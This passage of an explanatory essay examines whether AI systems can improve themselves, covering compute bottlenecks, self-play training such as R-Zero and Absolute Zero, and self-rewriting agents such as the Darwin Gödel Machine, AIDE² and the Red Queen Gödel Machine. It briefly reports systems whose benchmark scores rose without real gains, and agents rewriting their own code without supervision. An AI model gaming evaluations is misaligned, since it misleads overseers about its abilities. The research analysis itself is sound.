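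This affects estimates of r, which are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach's results as efficiency growth of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Combined with OpenAI's growth in research effort, the small-scale rate would give an r of about 0.35 and the frontier rate about 0.8. These comparisons are rough because the periods differ.

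The benefits of real algorithms end less abruptly than those in the table. A company with enough chips to train a 2023 model would gain 352-fold by replacing an LSTM with a transformer, without buying more chips. If a similar discovery remains to be made at the present scale, AI researchers could find it and benefit in the same way. A fixed supply of chips would only prevent the benefit from growing further with scale.

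The evidence also depends on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights and extended the trends to training runs of about 10²² operations. A small error in the LSTM's trend would change the result considerably, and researchers have spent much less time learning how to scale LSTMs than transformers. The study stops in 2023, so it does not cover the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

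### Cheaper and smaller experiments

The usual reply to the bottleneck argument is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed supply of chips would allow more and more experiments. Forethought argues that if researchers could train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments at that size.

Whether this works depends on how large an experiment needs to be. If models of a fixed level of performance are good enough for testing ideas, each gain in efficiency lets a company run more tests on the same chips. But in their second version, Whitfill and Wu assume that a useful experiment must use a certain fraction of the computing power that goes into the best model. In that case, better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments. A company with enough chips for ten can still run only ten, though each will produce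 a better model.

Small experiments might stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If experiments of that size were always informative, a company could run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one at full scale. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed reduction like this speeds up progress without changing the conditions for an explosion. To change those conditions, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, learning from experiments a thousandth of the full size, then a ten-thousandth, and so on.

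The transformer suggests this could be hard, because its advantage was much smaller at small scale. Some algorithms might even perform worse than existing ones in a small test but better in a large one. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at scale tend to need the most computing power to find and validate. OpenAI's success in predicting GPT-4's performance does not contradict this, since predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than discovering which new method will overtake it.

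AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment. They could find bugs before a run starts, analyse past results more thoroughly, choose more informative tests, and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. They could work more on prompts and harnesses, which need little computing power to test. Forethought suggests they might even move away from machine learning towards systems they design explicitly rather than train. With these options, a fixed supply of chips would be unlikely to stop progress immediately. But most of them can save only a limited amount of computing power. For example, once AI researchers have eliminated all bugs and wasted runs, they can't save any more that way.

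Forethought also raises an objection to its own view. In the past, each increase in computing power let researchers try previously impractical algorithms, so they could make the easiest discoveries at each new scale. If computing power stopped growing, they would have to keep searching among ideas that others had already explored, and returns could diminish faster than in the historical data.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

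More analysis of the same historical records is unlikely to resolve this, because people, chips and efficiency all grew together. Economists and AI researchers have therefore proposed experiments that change one thing at a time:

- To find out how much computing power matters, give different research teams randomly chosen amounts of it and compare how much they improve an algorithm.
- To find out whether small tests are enough, develop improvements in small models and then check how many still work in large ones.
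- To separate the effects of data and algorithms, train old and new kinds of model on old and new collections of text.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, have since compared data and algorithms. Their model recipes ranged from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2 and differed in features such as the training algorithm and how the network represents word positions. Their datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to newer collections such as UltraFineWeb, which are far larger and more carefully filtered. Taken at face value, their results mean that better data produced most of the progress between 2019 and 2024, but Patel and Han call that interpretation naive.

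If data did matter that much, the historical estimates of r would need another correction, since they attribute all of the gain to research on algorithms. The result would also be surprising, because Gundlach and colleagues, drawing on previous studies, allowed for at most a threefold gain from data, though they noted that newer collections such as UltraFineWeb could have a larger effect. A large gain from data would not necessarily rule out self-improvement. Part of the gain came from training a program to predict which text would improve a model, and AI agents could do that kind of work too.

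The comparison of LSTMs and transformers partly tests whether small experiments are enough. It shows that the size of an improvement can change greatly with scale, but it covers designs that were already known and does not measure how often small tests would miss a good new one. Testing this directly at the frontier would require a training run that very few organisations can afford.

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues were still asking AI companies to run a randomised trial in which teams receive different amounts of both labour and computing power. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest replacing some of the human researchers with AI agents. That could make the trial much cheaper, but the result would apply to people only if agents and people used computing power in similar ways. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would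 make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers could show which input they consider scarce, but managers have no experience of running a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips.

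## Experiments with models that train on tasks they set themselves

The historical data are hard to interpret because people, chips and algorithms all changed together. Small experiments are easier to interpret. In several recent ones, a language model sets its own tasks, attempts them and trains on the results, and researchers measure the gain from each round. No AI system does a researcher's job in these experiments, so if a model kept improving with outside inputs fixed, that would show that self-improvement can avoid saturation without full automation.

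Each round has four steps:

1. The model proposes tasks.
2. It attempts each task several times.
3. An evaluator checks the attempts.
4. Training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, and the updated model starts the next round.

### Self-play in board games

Self-play is older than language models. In the early 2000s, Jürgen Schmidhuber explored a pair of agents in which one invents questions for the other to answer (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, *Absolute Zero*, 2025). The method's best-known success is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. Given only the rules, it learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and beat the strongest programs of the time.

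AlphaZero's network takes a position and suggests moves. The program then searches through likely continuations and usually finds a better move than the network first suggested. Training brings the network's suggestions closer to the search results, so the next search starts from a better network. Training also teaches the network to predict who will win.

This loop could run for a long time because it had a perfect evaluator and an evenly matched opponent. The rules determine who won, and the program can't learn to make them reward a lost game. The opponent is a copy of the program, so it improves at the same pace and either side can win. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, so the results don't help them tell good moves from bad ones.

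The same design limited AlphaZero to one game at a time. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess training loop had no way to add Go as a task. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, points out that a fixed chess score defines a bounded task, while an intelligence explosion would involve new subjects, new goals and better ways of judging success. Chess skill also cannot improve beyond perfect play.

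### R-Zero's four rounds

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to mathematics questions. It started with two copies of one language model, called the Challenger and the Solver, and used no questions or answers written by people.

The Challenger trains first. For each question it writes, the Solver produces ten answers, and the most common one counts as correct. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the ten match that answer, and zero when all of them do. If the Solver succeeds on a question with probability p, the lower bound on how much it can learn from that question is proportional to p(1 − p). The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the Solver succeeds half the time, but about 0.01 when it succeeds 99% of the time. The Challenger also loses some reward for writing many similar questions.

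It then writes 8,000 questions, and the program keeps those where three to seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver trains on these, earning a reward whenever its answer matches the label. The table gives the Solver's average score, out of 100, on seven mathematics tests.

| Number of weights | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
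| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The largest model gained 5.5 points in the first round, 0.4 in the second and 0.6 in the third, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. About 84% of its gain over the first three rounds came from the first. The tests did not cause the plateau, because scores near 50 leave plenty of room for improvement. All three models ended well above their starting scores, but none was still improving steadily.

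Larger models declined later, and Huang and colleagues conclude that size only delays the decline. They tested three fairly small models, though, which is not much evidence about far larger ones. Huang called the work a proof of concept in an interview with VentureBeat for *Forget data labeling*, and acknowledged that falling label quality was a fundamental problem.

### Wrong labels and repetitive tasks

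Huang and colleagues measured the labels' accuracy by treating the answers of a stronger model, GPT-4o, as correct. Accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. In a separate check with Google's Gemini, it fell from 71% to 42% over four rounds.

This is partly because the Challenger succeeded in making the questions harder. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's. The Challenger's reward makes the problem worse because it favours questions that split the Solver's answers, and the most common answer is least reliable on those questions. R-Zero's labels therefore tend to become less accurate as its questions get harder.

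When a label is wrong, the Solver learns to repeat a common mistake. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop. When the same weights produce and judge the answers, the judge tends to make the same errors it should catch. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Tan and colleagues that rewards tied to a model's confidence favour the mistakes it is most confident about.

In one test, Huang and colleagues used a single model for both roles instead of two copies. Its score peaked at 47.3 after the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth. Its labels were less accurate in every round, which they attribute to overconfidence. Training the two roles separately helped, even though both copies started with the same weights.

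Inaccurate labels cannot be the whole explanation. The smallest model peaked when 71% of its labels were correct, whereas the largest kept improving until only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may also have suffered from a loss of variety. When they removed the penalty for similar questions, the largest model's score dropped from 49.1 to 45.8. Chen and colleagues describe other loops in which the proposer settled on a narrow band of problems that earned a high reward. The evidence on variety is less direct than the evidence on labels, because Huang and colleagues did not report how varied the questions were in each round.

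Voting also has a built-in limit. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions many times, averaging 50 correct per attempt, and its most common answer is correct on 70 of them. Training it always to give its most common answer raises its score from 50 to 70. After that, its answers to each question all agree, so another vote on the same questions adds nothing. Repeating the process with new questions can help, but only if the model's most common answers to them are correct often enough.

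The loop cannot detect its own decline either, because the Solver's answers could agree just as closely on a mistake as on the truth. Huang and colleagues knew that the largest model had peaked in the third round because they tested it on questions with known answers. Human-labelled data also remained useful for training. A model trained with R-Zero and then on human-labelled questions scored 2.35 points higher than one trained on the human-labelled questions alone.

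### Letting a program check the answers

*Absolute Zero* replaces the vote with a Python interpreter. One model both proposes and solves tasks, each built from a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Before accepting a task, the system runs the program twice to check that it works and gives the same result both times. The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

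This design lets the model set problems it cannot yet solve. For example, it could write a program that multiplies two numbers and choose two large primes as the input. Python computes the product at once, but recovering the primes from it is much harder. In R-Zero, by contrast, the labels come from the Solver, so they become unreliable as the questions become difficult.

The rewards for proposing tasks reflect this difference.

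| Share of attempts that succeed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in R-Zero | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Reward in Absolute Zero | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

R-Zero counts an answer as correct if it matches the most common answer. When few answers agree, the question may be hard, ambiguous or impossible, and the vote doesn't show which. Absolute Zero can reward very hard tasks because running Python has already confirmed that an answer exists. It gives no reward for tasks the model never solves, since they provide no successful attempts to learn from.

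Zhao and colleagues tested coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. Their average scores on programming and mathematics tests rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. On tasks like those used in training, the smallest model levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps. The paper reports no reversal like R-Zero's, but it does not establish how much more the larger models could have improved.

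The trend with size looks promising because acceleration requires more capable systems to make larger gains. But comparing models of different sizes cannot test whether a model's own improvement leads it to make larger gains later, as a self-sustaining loop requires. The larger models were more capable because their developers had given them more weights and more pretraining, not because they had improved themselves.

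The models improved more in mathematics than in programming, even though they practised only on programs. The 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 15.2 points in mathematics and 5.0 in programming. Training with an evaluator that works in one subject can therefore improve performance in another. But mathematics and programming require similar reasoning, so this result does not show that practice with programs would teach a model to negotiate or run a business.

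Better checking does not always lead to larger gains at first. When Huang and colleagues ran both methods on the same 4-billion-weight model, R-Zero scored 49.9 on the mathematics tests and Absolute Zero scored 46.4. On an 8-billion-weight model, the scores were 53.7 and 52.7. R-Zero practised on mathematics questions, which were closer to the tests, and in a short experiment this may have mattered more than its wrong labels.

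*Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search environment instead of an interpreter. A proposer writes questions that take several searches to answer, and a solver searches for the answers. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, which pushes it towards harder ones. Searching provides facts that the model may not have learned, although the retrieved documents can be wrong.

Training can be unstable even with a reliable evaluator. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin in which a model learned to write code and was rewarded only when the code worked. The share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. Another study in their survey found that self-play collapses unless developers control which examples enter the training set and keep the reward tied to something real. Exact checking meets only the second requirement.

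### What the proofs rule out

Zenil analyses a simpler loop, in which each model trains only to imitate its predecessor's output. A successor that does this perfectly assigns the same probabilities to texts as its predecessor, so it is no better. Improvement requires something besides imitation that favours some outputs over others.

Now suppose that part of the training data comes from an outside source with probabilities P. If α is the outside share in a given round, the next model's probabilities are

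αP + (1 − α)Q

Each round removes a fraction α of the remaining difference between the model and the outside source. Zenil at first argued that the process must degenerate if the outside share shrinks towards zero, and Chen and colleagues' survey describes that version of the claim. The current version of the paper shows that this was too strong. The difference shrinks towards zero if and only if the outside shares add up to infinity. If the share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, only about 1% of the original difference remains after 100 rounds, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If the share is a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth and so on, about half the difference remains for ever.

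Even in the favourable case, the model only matches P, so a loop that imitates human writing perfectly would not surpass it. SPIN, an earlier method in which a language model trains against its previous version, has the same limit. Chen and colleagues report a proof that it converges to the distribution of its training data.

Zenil also proves that repeated copying reduces variety, because rare outputs disappear by chance and cannot return. Variety here is the probability that two randomly chosen outputs differ. If each generation consists of N samples from the one before, variety falls by an average of 1/N of its current value each round. With 100 samples it halves after about 69 rounds, and with 1,000 samples after about 693. This result assumes that each new set of samples replaces the old data and that no output has an advantage over another. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping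 old data or adding new data.

These proofs do not apply directly to R-Zero or Absolute Zero, which reward some answers more than others. R-Zero's reward comes from the model's own answers, so it can push training in the wrong direction. In Absolute Zero, Python determines which answers are right. Zenil's argument therefore does not settle how far a loop with an independent evaluator can go, even if the model writes all the training examples.

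Another limit is that calculation cannot produce more information about the world than its inputs contain. It can only reveal what those inputs already imply, as when a computer factors a large number. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so AlphaZero could keep improving without any new facts. But a model may not have enough evidence to determine whether a new drug is safe, however long it calculates.

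Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a different requirement, based on John von Neumann's idea that only machines above a certain level of complexity can build machines at least as complex as themselves. They suggest that the threshold for AI may be introspection, a system's ability to simulate its own workings and use the result to choose changes. They construct a program that can do this, but find no evidence that current language models can do so fully. Their argument concerns systems that can redesign every part of themselves. AlphaZero improved a great deal without this ability, so introspection is not necessary for self-improvement in general.

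They also prove that no evaluator can correctly decide, for every possible change to a program, whether the change is an improvement. A system can still make progress on particular tasks by testing a change and keeping it if the results are better.

### When a loop counts as closed

Zenil's conclusions may seem to conflict with those of Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*. Schaul considers an agent that learns only from language produced inside a closed system and calls this Socratic learning, after the philosopher who sought knowledge through dialogue. Schaul argues that such an agent could master any desired ability if three conditions hold:

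- The feedback is informative enough, and remains aligned with what an outside observer wants.
- The agent's experience is varied enough to cover everything the observer cares about.
- The agent has enough capacity and computing power.

This is a position paper and does not prove its claims. But R-Zero's two likely problems correspond closely to the first two conditions, since inaccurate labels are bad feedback and repetitive questions give poor coverage. Bad feedback is especially hard to fix from within the training loop, because reinforcement learning relies on correct feedback to improve an agent's behaviour and has no way to correct the feedback itself.

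Zenil and Schaul differ mainly in what they count as outside the system. Zenil counts a signal as external if the model's output does not determine it. Schaul calls a system closed if no new information enters once it is running, even if its designers built tools into it. Here is how the two definitions apply to several kinds of feedback.

| Source of feedback | External signal under Zenil's definition? | Allowed in Schaul's closed system? |
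|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game | Yes | Yes |
| Proof checker | Yes | Yes |
| Code interpreter | Yes | Yes |
| Vote among the model's own answers | No | Yes, but it may drift from the truth |
| Experiments in the physical world | Yes | No |

Schaul therefore counts a system with a built-in proof checker as closed, while Zenil counts it as externally grounded. Both accept that it could keep improving. Schaul's hypothetical example is an agent that earns a reward for each new proof the checker accepts and collects intermediate results until it proves the Riemann hypothesis. Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty of finding good feedback.

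Experiments in the physical world can reveal unknown facts about subjects like chemistry, which the other sources cannot. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, and an interpreter can run a program, but neither can establish a new chemical fact. Experiments are much slower, though, so a loop that depends on them has a longer generation time.

Even a little outside feedback can help. Chen and colleagues describe the Mirror Loop study, in which models criticised and rewrote their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round made it rise again. The models did not train on the results, so the experiment concerns revision, not lasting improvement. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that nobody knows how little outside feedback is enough.

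### Automating the creation of training tasks

Schaul proposes addressing the feedback problem with many language games, each with its own rules and score. A reliable score is easier to design for one narrow game than for everything at once. A higher-level process would choose which games the agent plays and drop those that do not help.

Nesov's proposal is similar. Companies already improve models with large collections of RLVR tasks, but people still do much of the work of creating the tasks. If AI systems took over that work during training, they could find a weakness, write tasks and automatic checks for it, and train the next model on them. Such a loop, called "prosaic RSI" (a term Clark uses more broadly), could make models superhuman at many tasks without improving the learning algorithm.

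In *Sparks of RSI?*, Nesov argues that better harnesses and methods of learning after release could not by themselves make a language model good at chess or fluent in a new area of mathematics. Automated RLVR might do both. It also would not be limited to one game, as AlphaZero was, because the system could keep adding new kinds of task.

The technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) objects in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* that self-set tasks change what a model learns, but people still design how it learns. The writer therefore considers this self-training, not full RSI. Zhang and colleagues, following Roman Yampolskiy, similarly distinguish weak RSI, which improves performance within a fixed algorithm and inevitably brings diminishing returns, from strong RSI, which improves the ability to improve.

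The distinction is useful, but a system can still improve a great deal under a fixed learning algorithm. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play without any change to its learning procedure. A model that gets better at writing training tasks also improves part of the process that produces its successor. How quickly returns diminish depends on how many useful skills remain to be trained and how well they transfer to other tasks.

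Some systems also change part of how they learn. The same article describes SEAL, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which a model reads new information, writes its own training examples, and can suggest training settings. The system trains a copy of the model using these examples and settings, then rewards the choices that improve test results. After two rounds of this, the model's accuracy after learning new information rose from 32.7% to 47.0%. But judging each set of choices requires a separate round of training, and repeated updates can erase earlier abilities.

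Another participant in *Sparks of RSI?* sees the lack of continual learning as the main obstacle, because current models forget too quickly and make poor use of long contexts. This obstacle matters less for Nesov's proposal, since new skills would enter the weights during training. Running such a loop after release would be harder, because the model would have to learn from fewer examples and a cloud service normally uses the same weights for millions of people. Small sets of extra weights for each user could hold short updates but might not be enough for long training.

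The most serious difficulty is giving each model-written task a reliable check. In Absolute Zero, the interpreter supplies the answer to every task, but a more ambitious task may need its own test program. Chen and colleagues note that when a system writes both code and tests, the tests can share the code's mistakes. They also report that rewards written by language models are often based on misunderstandings of the environment. A company could ask people to inspect a sample of the checks, but human review would limit how quickly the collection of tasks could grow.

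Zenil considers evaluation the hard part of any broad form of RSI, because the evaluator may itself have to improve. Scientists studying something unfamiliar have to decide what to measure and which experiments would separate rival explanations, so they cannot just maximise a fixed score. An AI system could write excellent tasks for skills that programs can check and still be unable to write good ones for this kind of work.

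The loop can strengthen itself only if better models also set better tasks. To test whether training the proposer helped, both experiments compared a trained proposer with an untrained one.

| Experiment | Starting score | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 4 billion weights | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, 8 billion weights | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero, 7 billion weights | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |

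The R-Zero scores cover only mathematics, while the Absolute Zero scores also cover programming. Training the proposer helped in all three cases, but for the two larger models most of the gain came from practising on tasks that an untrained proposer could already write.

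## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own program

Self-training often levelled off after a round or two, and each round required updating the model's weights. Other researchers keep the weights fixed and let an agent edit its own harness, the program that runs around the model. The agent proposes a change, an evaluator tests the new version, and good versions become the starting point for further changes. Because this involves no training, the length of each round depends mostly on how long the tests take.

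Programs that revise themselves are much older than language models. Douglas Lenat's program AM explored mathematics using heuristics, rules of thumb about which topics and experiments were likely to be fruitful. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute AM's limits to its inability to find powerful heuristics for the new fields it uncovered. Its successor, described in Lenat's *EURISKO*, could learn new heuristics as well as new concepts. In 1981 EURISKO easily won a tournament of the space war game Traveller with a fleet based on principles it had discovered, although the journalist George Johnson notes that it had some help from Lenat. But EURISKO too eventually stopped finding good new heuristics, even though it could revise its own.

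In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter design, the Gödel machine. This hypothetical program changes its own code only when it finds a proof that the change would increase its expected utility, meaning how well it can expect to achieve its goal. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no one had a feasible version until powerful language-model agents arrived, and these agents test their changes instead of proving that they help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain why proof is impractical. Even an apparently useful change, such as giving a coding agent a new testing tool, has effects that depend on how the model was trained and on the task, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another.

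### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues started with a simple coding agent that had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Their system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one, and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. High-scoring agents are more likely choices, and so are agents with few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
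2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes one new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it does well, it attempts more.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The third step saves money, because running the full benchmark on every new agent would be expensive. The fourth step helps the search escape dead ends. Suppose an agent needs both a new file viewer and a new editor to improve, and either one alone makes it slightly worse. The archive keeps the weaker agent with the first change, so the second can be added later. A system that kept only its best agent would discard the first change and never reach the combination.

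Over 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a multi-language coding test, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs, and a step for reviewing proposed solutions. Many of these features also helped with other models and benchmarks. The language models stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues think such agents could also rewrite the scripts that train models, but left this for future work.

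The full system outperformed two versions that each lacked one component. In one version, the original agent produced all the new agents, so the agent making the changes never improved. The other version had no archive, and each agent built on the most recent one.

The SWE-bench score means less today than it did in 2025. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of its tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that this subset had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws affect the comparisons with the two reduced versions less, since every version used the same model and tasks.

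### Better agents and better improvers

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving itself. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which also uses one agent as both improver and improved, expresses the hope that gains in coding will compound. The assumption is plausible because editing a harness is a programming task, but fixing bugs in other people's software is a different skill from deciding which feature an agent lacks.

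Later results cast doubt on the assumption. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) note that an agent's own success rate poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026), therefore selects parents by the results of their whole family. In the invented example below, it would prefer agent B, although A is the better coder.

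| | Tasks the agent solved | Tasks its descendants solved | Family success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 of 100 | 90 of 300 | 35% |
| Agent B | 40 of 100 | 200 of 400 | 48% |

Outside programming, skill at a task is even less closely tied to skill at self-improvement. An agent that gets better at judging scientific papers does not automatically get better at rewriting its own code, as The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* points out. Researchers at Meta and several universities therefore built "hyperagents", in which the part that solves tasks and the part that modifies the agent share one editable program. The second part can also rewrite itself. The hyperagents' score at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an established system that did not change. On Polyglot they did about as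 well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine, although their design was not specific to coding.

*Hyperagents* (2026) also measured skill at improvement directly. The researchers kept an improver fixed, let it produce new agents for 50 rounds, and recorded how much better the best new agent was than the first. In a field new to the system, improvers from the original Darwin Gödel Machine produced gains of about zero, whether or not they had already improved themselves in other fields. An unimproved hyperagent also produced a median gain of zero, but hyperagents that had already improved themselves in other fields produced substantial gains.

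This is some of the best evidence so far that a system can get better at making improvements. But it comes from one comparison, between an improver that achieved almost nothing and one that achieved something. For a loop to sustain its own acceleration, it would need more advances of this kind, each made by the improver that the previous advance produced.

### AIDE²: eight days without supervision

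In July 2026 the company Weco AI announced AIDE², which applies the same idea to agents that do AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues published updated results that September in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026).

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code. Its tasks include training machine-learning models, devising algorithms for hard combinatorial puzzles, and improving the harnesses of other agents. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's program and keeps the new version only if it scores higher than the best one so far.

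Two rules make the grades more trustworthy. Every version gets the same dollar budget for each task to cover both the language model and running its code, so it cannot earn a higher grade by spending more. While it works, it is shown only a public score, and its grade comes from data that is always hidden from it.

The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. The outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, the last of them at step 85. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which human engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. About 60% of the gain therefore only brought a deliberately simplified starting agent up to the level of an existing design, and the rest went beyond it. Two further runs of the same kind accepted two and four rewrites.

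Picking the highest of many noisy grades favours lucky versions, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four outside benchmarks not used for selection: programming contests, machine-learning competitions, realistic research code and weather forecasting. The final agent matched or beat Weco's production agent on all four. Later versions were better at the tasks used for selection, but the final agent's ancestor from step 47 beat it on the machine-learning competitions and weather forecasting.

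Weather forecasting was the most distant from those tasks. The agents had to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting model. In all three attempts, both improved versions found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods. The starting agent and the production agent each came close to that solution in at most one attempt.

The accepted rewrites mostly changed how the agent uses its budget. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its attempts descended from one early draft. The final version divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also gives the language model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of their full history. This made a typical prompt 7 times shorter on one outside benchmark and about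 50 times shorter on two others, leaving more of the budget for new attempts.

One added rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions that scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the outside tests, they found that the rule had never changed the agent's choice. They say the final program is complex and that it is unclear which parts produce the gains. If useless additions accumulate, later rewrites could become harder.

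AIDE² is a closed loop without full automation of AI research. People chose the tasks, the budgets, the language models and the rule for accepting rewrites, and the agent worked alone within those limits. But part of the loop was missing from the eight-day run, because Weco's production agent proposed all 99 rewrites and the improved agents never took over that job. The improver therefore stayed constant, like a fixed human staff in Jones's model, and the run could not show whether progress would speed up once the improver benefited from its own work.

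### Testing whether the improver has improved

Weco calls the missing step "ignition": an improved agent has to be better at producing the next improvement than the agent that produced it. A fair test could work as follows:

- Give the old and new agents the same third agent to improve.
- Give both the same language model, budget and tasks.
- Repeat the process many times for each, because the results depend partly on luck.
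- Compare the agents they produce on tasks that neither has used.

Srikanth and colleagues ran a small version of this test. They had two agents rewrite the agent from step 47. One was the step-47 agent itself, and the other was the production agent that had created it. Each had three runs of 50 steps. The step-47 agent's runs ended at an average grade of 0.780 and the production agent's at 0.782, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

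The one hint of progress was that the new improver came close to its final grade after about 20 steps on average, while the old one needed about 40. If these tasks leave little room for improvement above 0.78, two improvers of very different ability could finish with the same grade, and speed would be a better measure of their ability. But with only three runs each, the difference in speed could be due to chance.

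If the final grades varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.01, the researchers would need about 16 runs per improver to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 at the 5% significance level. They would need about 63 to detect a difference of 0.005. Each run would take around four days at the pace of the main run. Srikanth and colleagues say a conclusive test would be prohibitively expensive, partly because they would also have to test every resulting agent on the outside benchmarks.

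Even a clear pass would not show that the loop accelerates. To make the comparison fair, the test starts both improvers from the same agent, but in a real loop each new improver starts from a better agent, which is harder to improve. The invented numbers below illustrate how results from the test and a real loop can differ. Each number is the percentage gain in research efficiency that an agent produces with the same budget.

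| Agent doing the improving | Gain when all improve version 0 | Gain when each improves itself |
|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Version 1 | 12% | 9% |
| Version 2 | 14% | 8% |

Each version in the table is a better improver than the last, so the loop passes the ignition test every time. Its gains still shrink because easy improvements run out faster than the agents' skill grows. In Burtsev's terms, the middle column measures the recursive gain, and the last column also includes the frontier hardness. If each round takes the same time, growth accelerates only if the figures in the last column rise. Testing whether the loop sustains itself therefore requires both comparisons over several generations.

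Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) quotes Weco's July report as saying that the company did not believe the current system was near an intelligence explosion. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey of the field that some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but only in limited settings, and that no study has established that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

### Changing the evaluator along with the agent

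In some of these loops, scores rose without a matching rise in ability. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* reports changes to Sakana's own systems that passed benchmarks but failed in use. A fixed test can also stop progress, because once every new version passes, the test can't show which is best. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, Alex Iacob argues that a self-improving agent can get only as good as the test that scores it. That holds for a fixed set of questions, though not for a proof checker.

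Iacob's team at Cambridge and collaborators including researchers at the chip company Nvidia responded by letting the evaluator improve too. They named their system the Red Queen Gödel Machine after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

The system keeps an archive, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, but each entry contains evaluators as well as agents that do the task. For example, one entry might hold a program that writes code and another that reviews it. The search proceeds in periods called epochs:

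1. During an epoch, one evaluator stays fixed and scores all the agents, so their scores are comparable.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on examples with trusted answers, such as proofs that people have graded.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on those examples.
4. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and keeps the rest.

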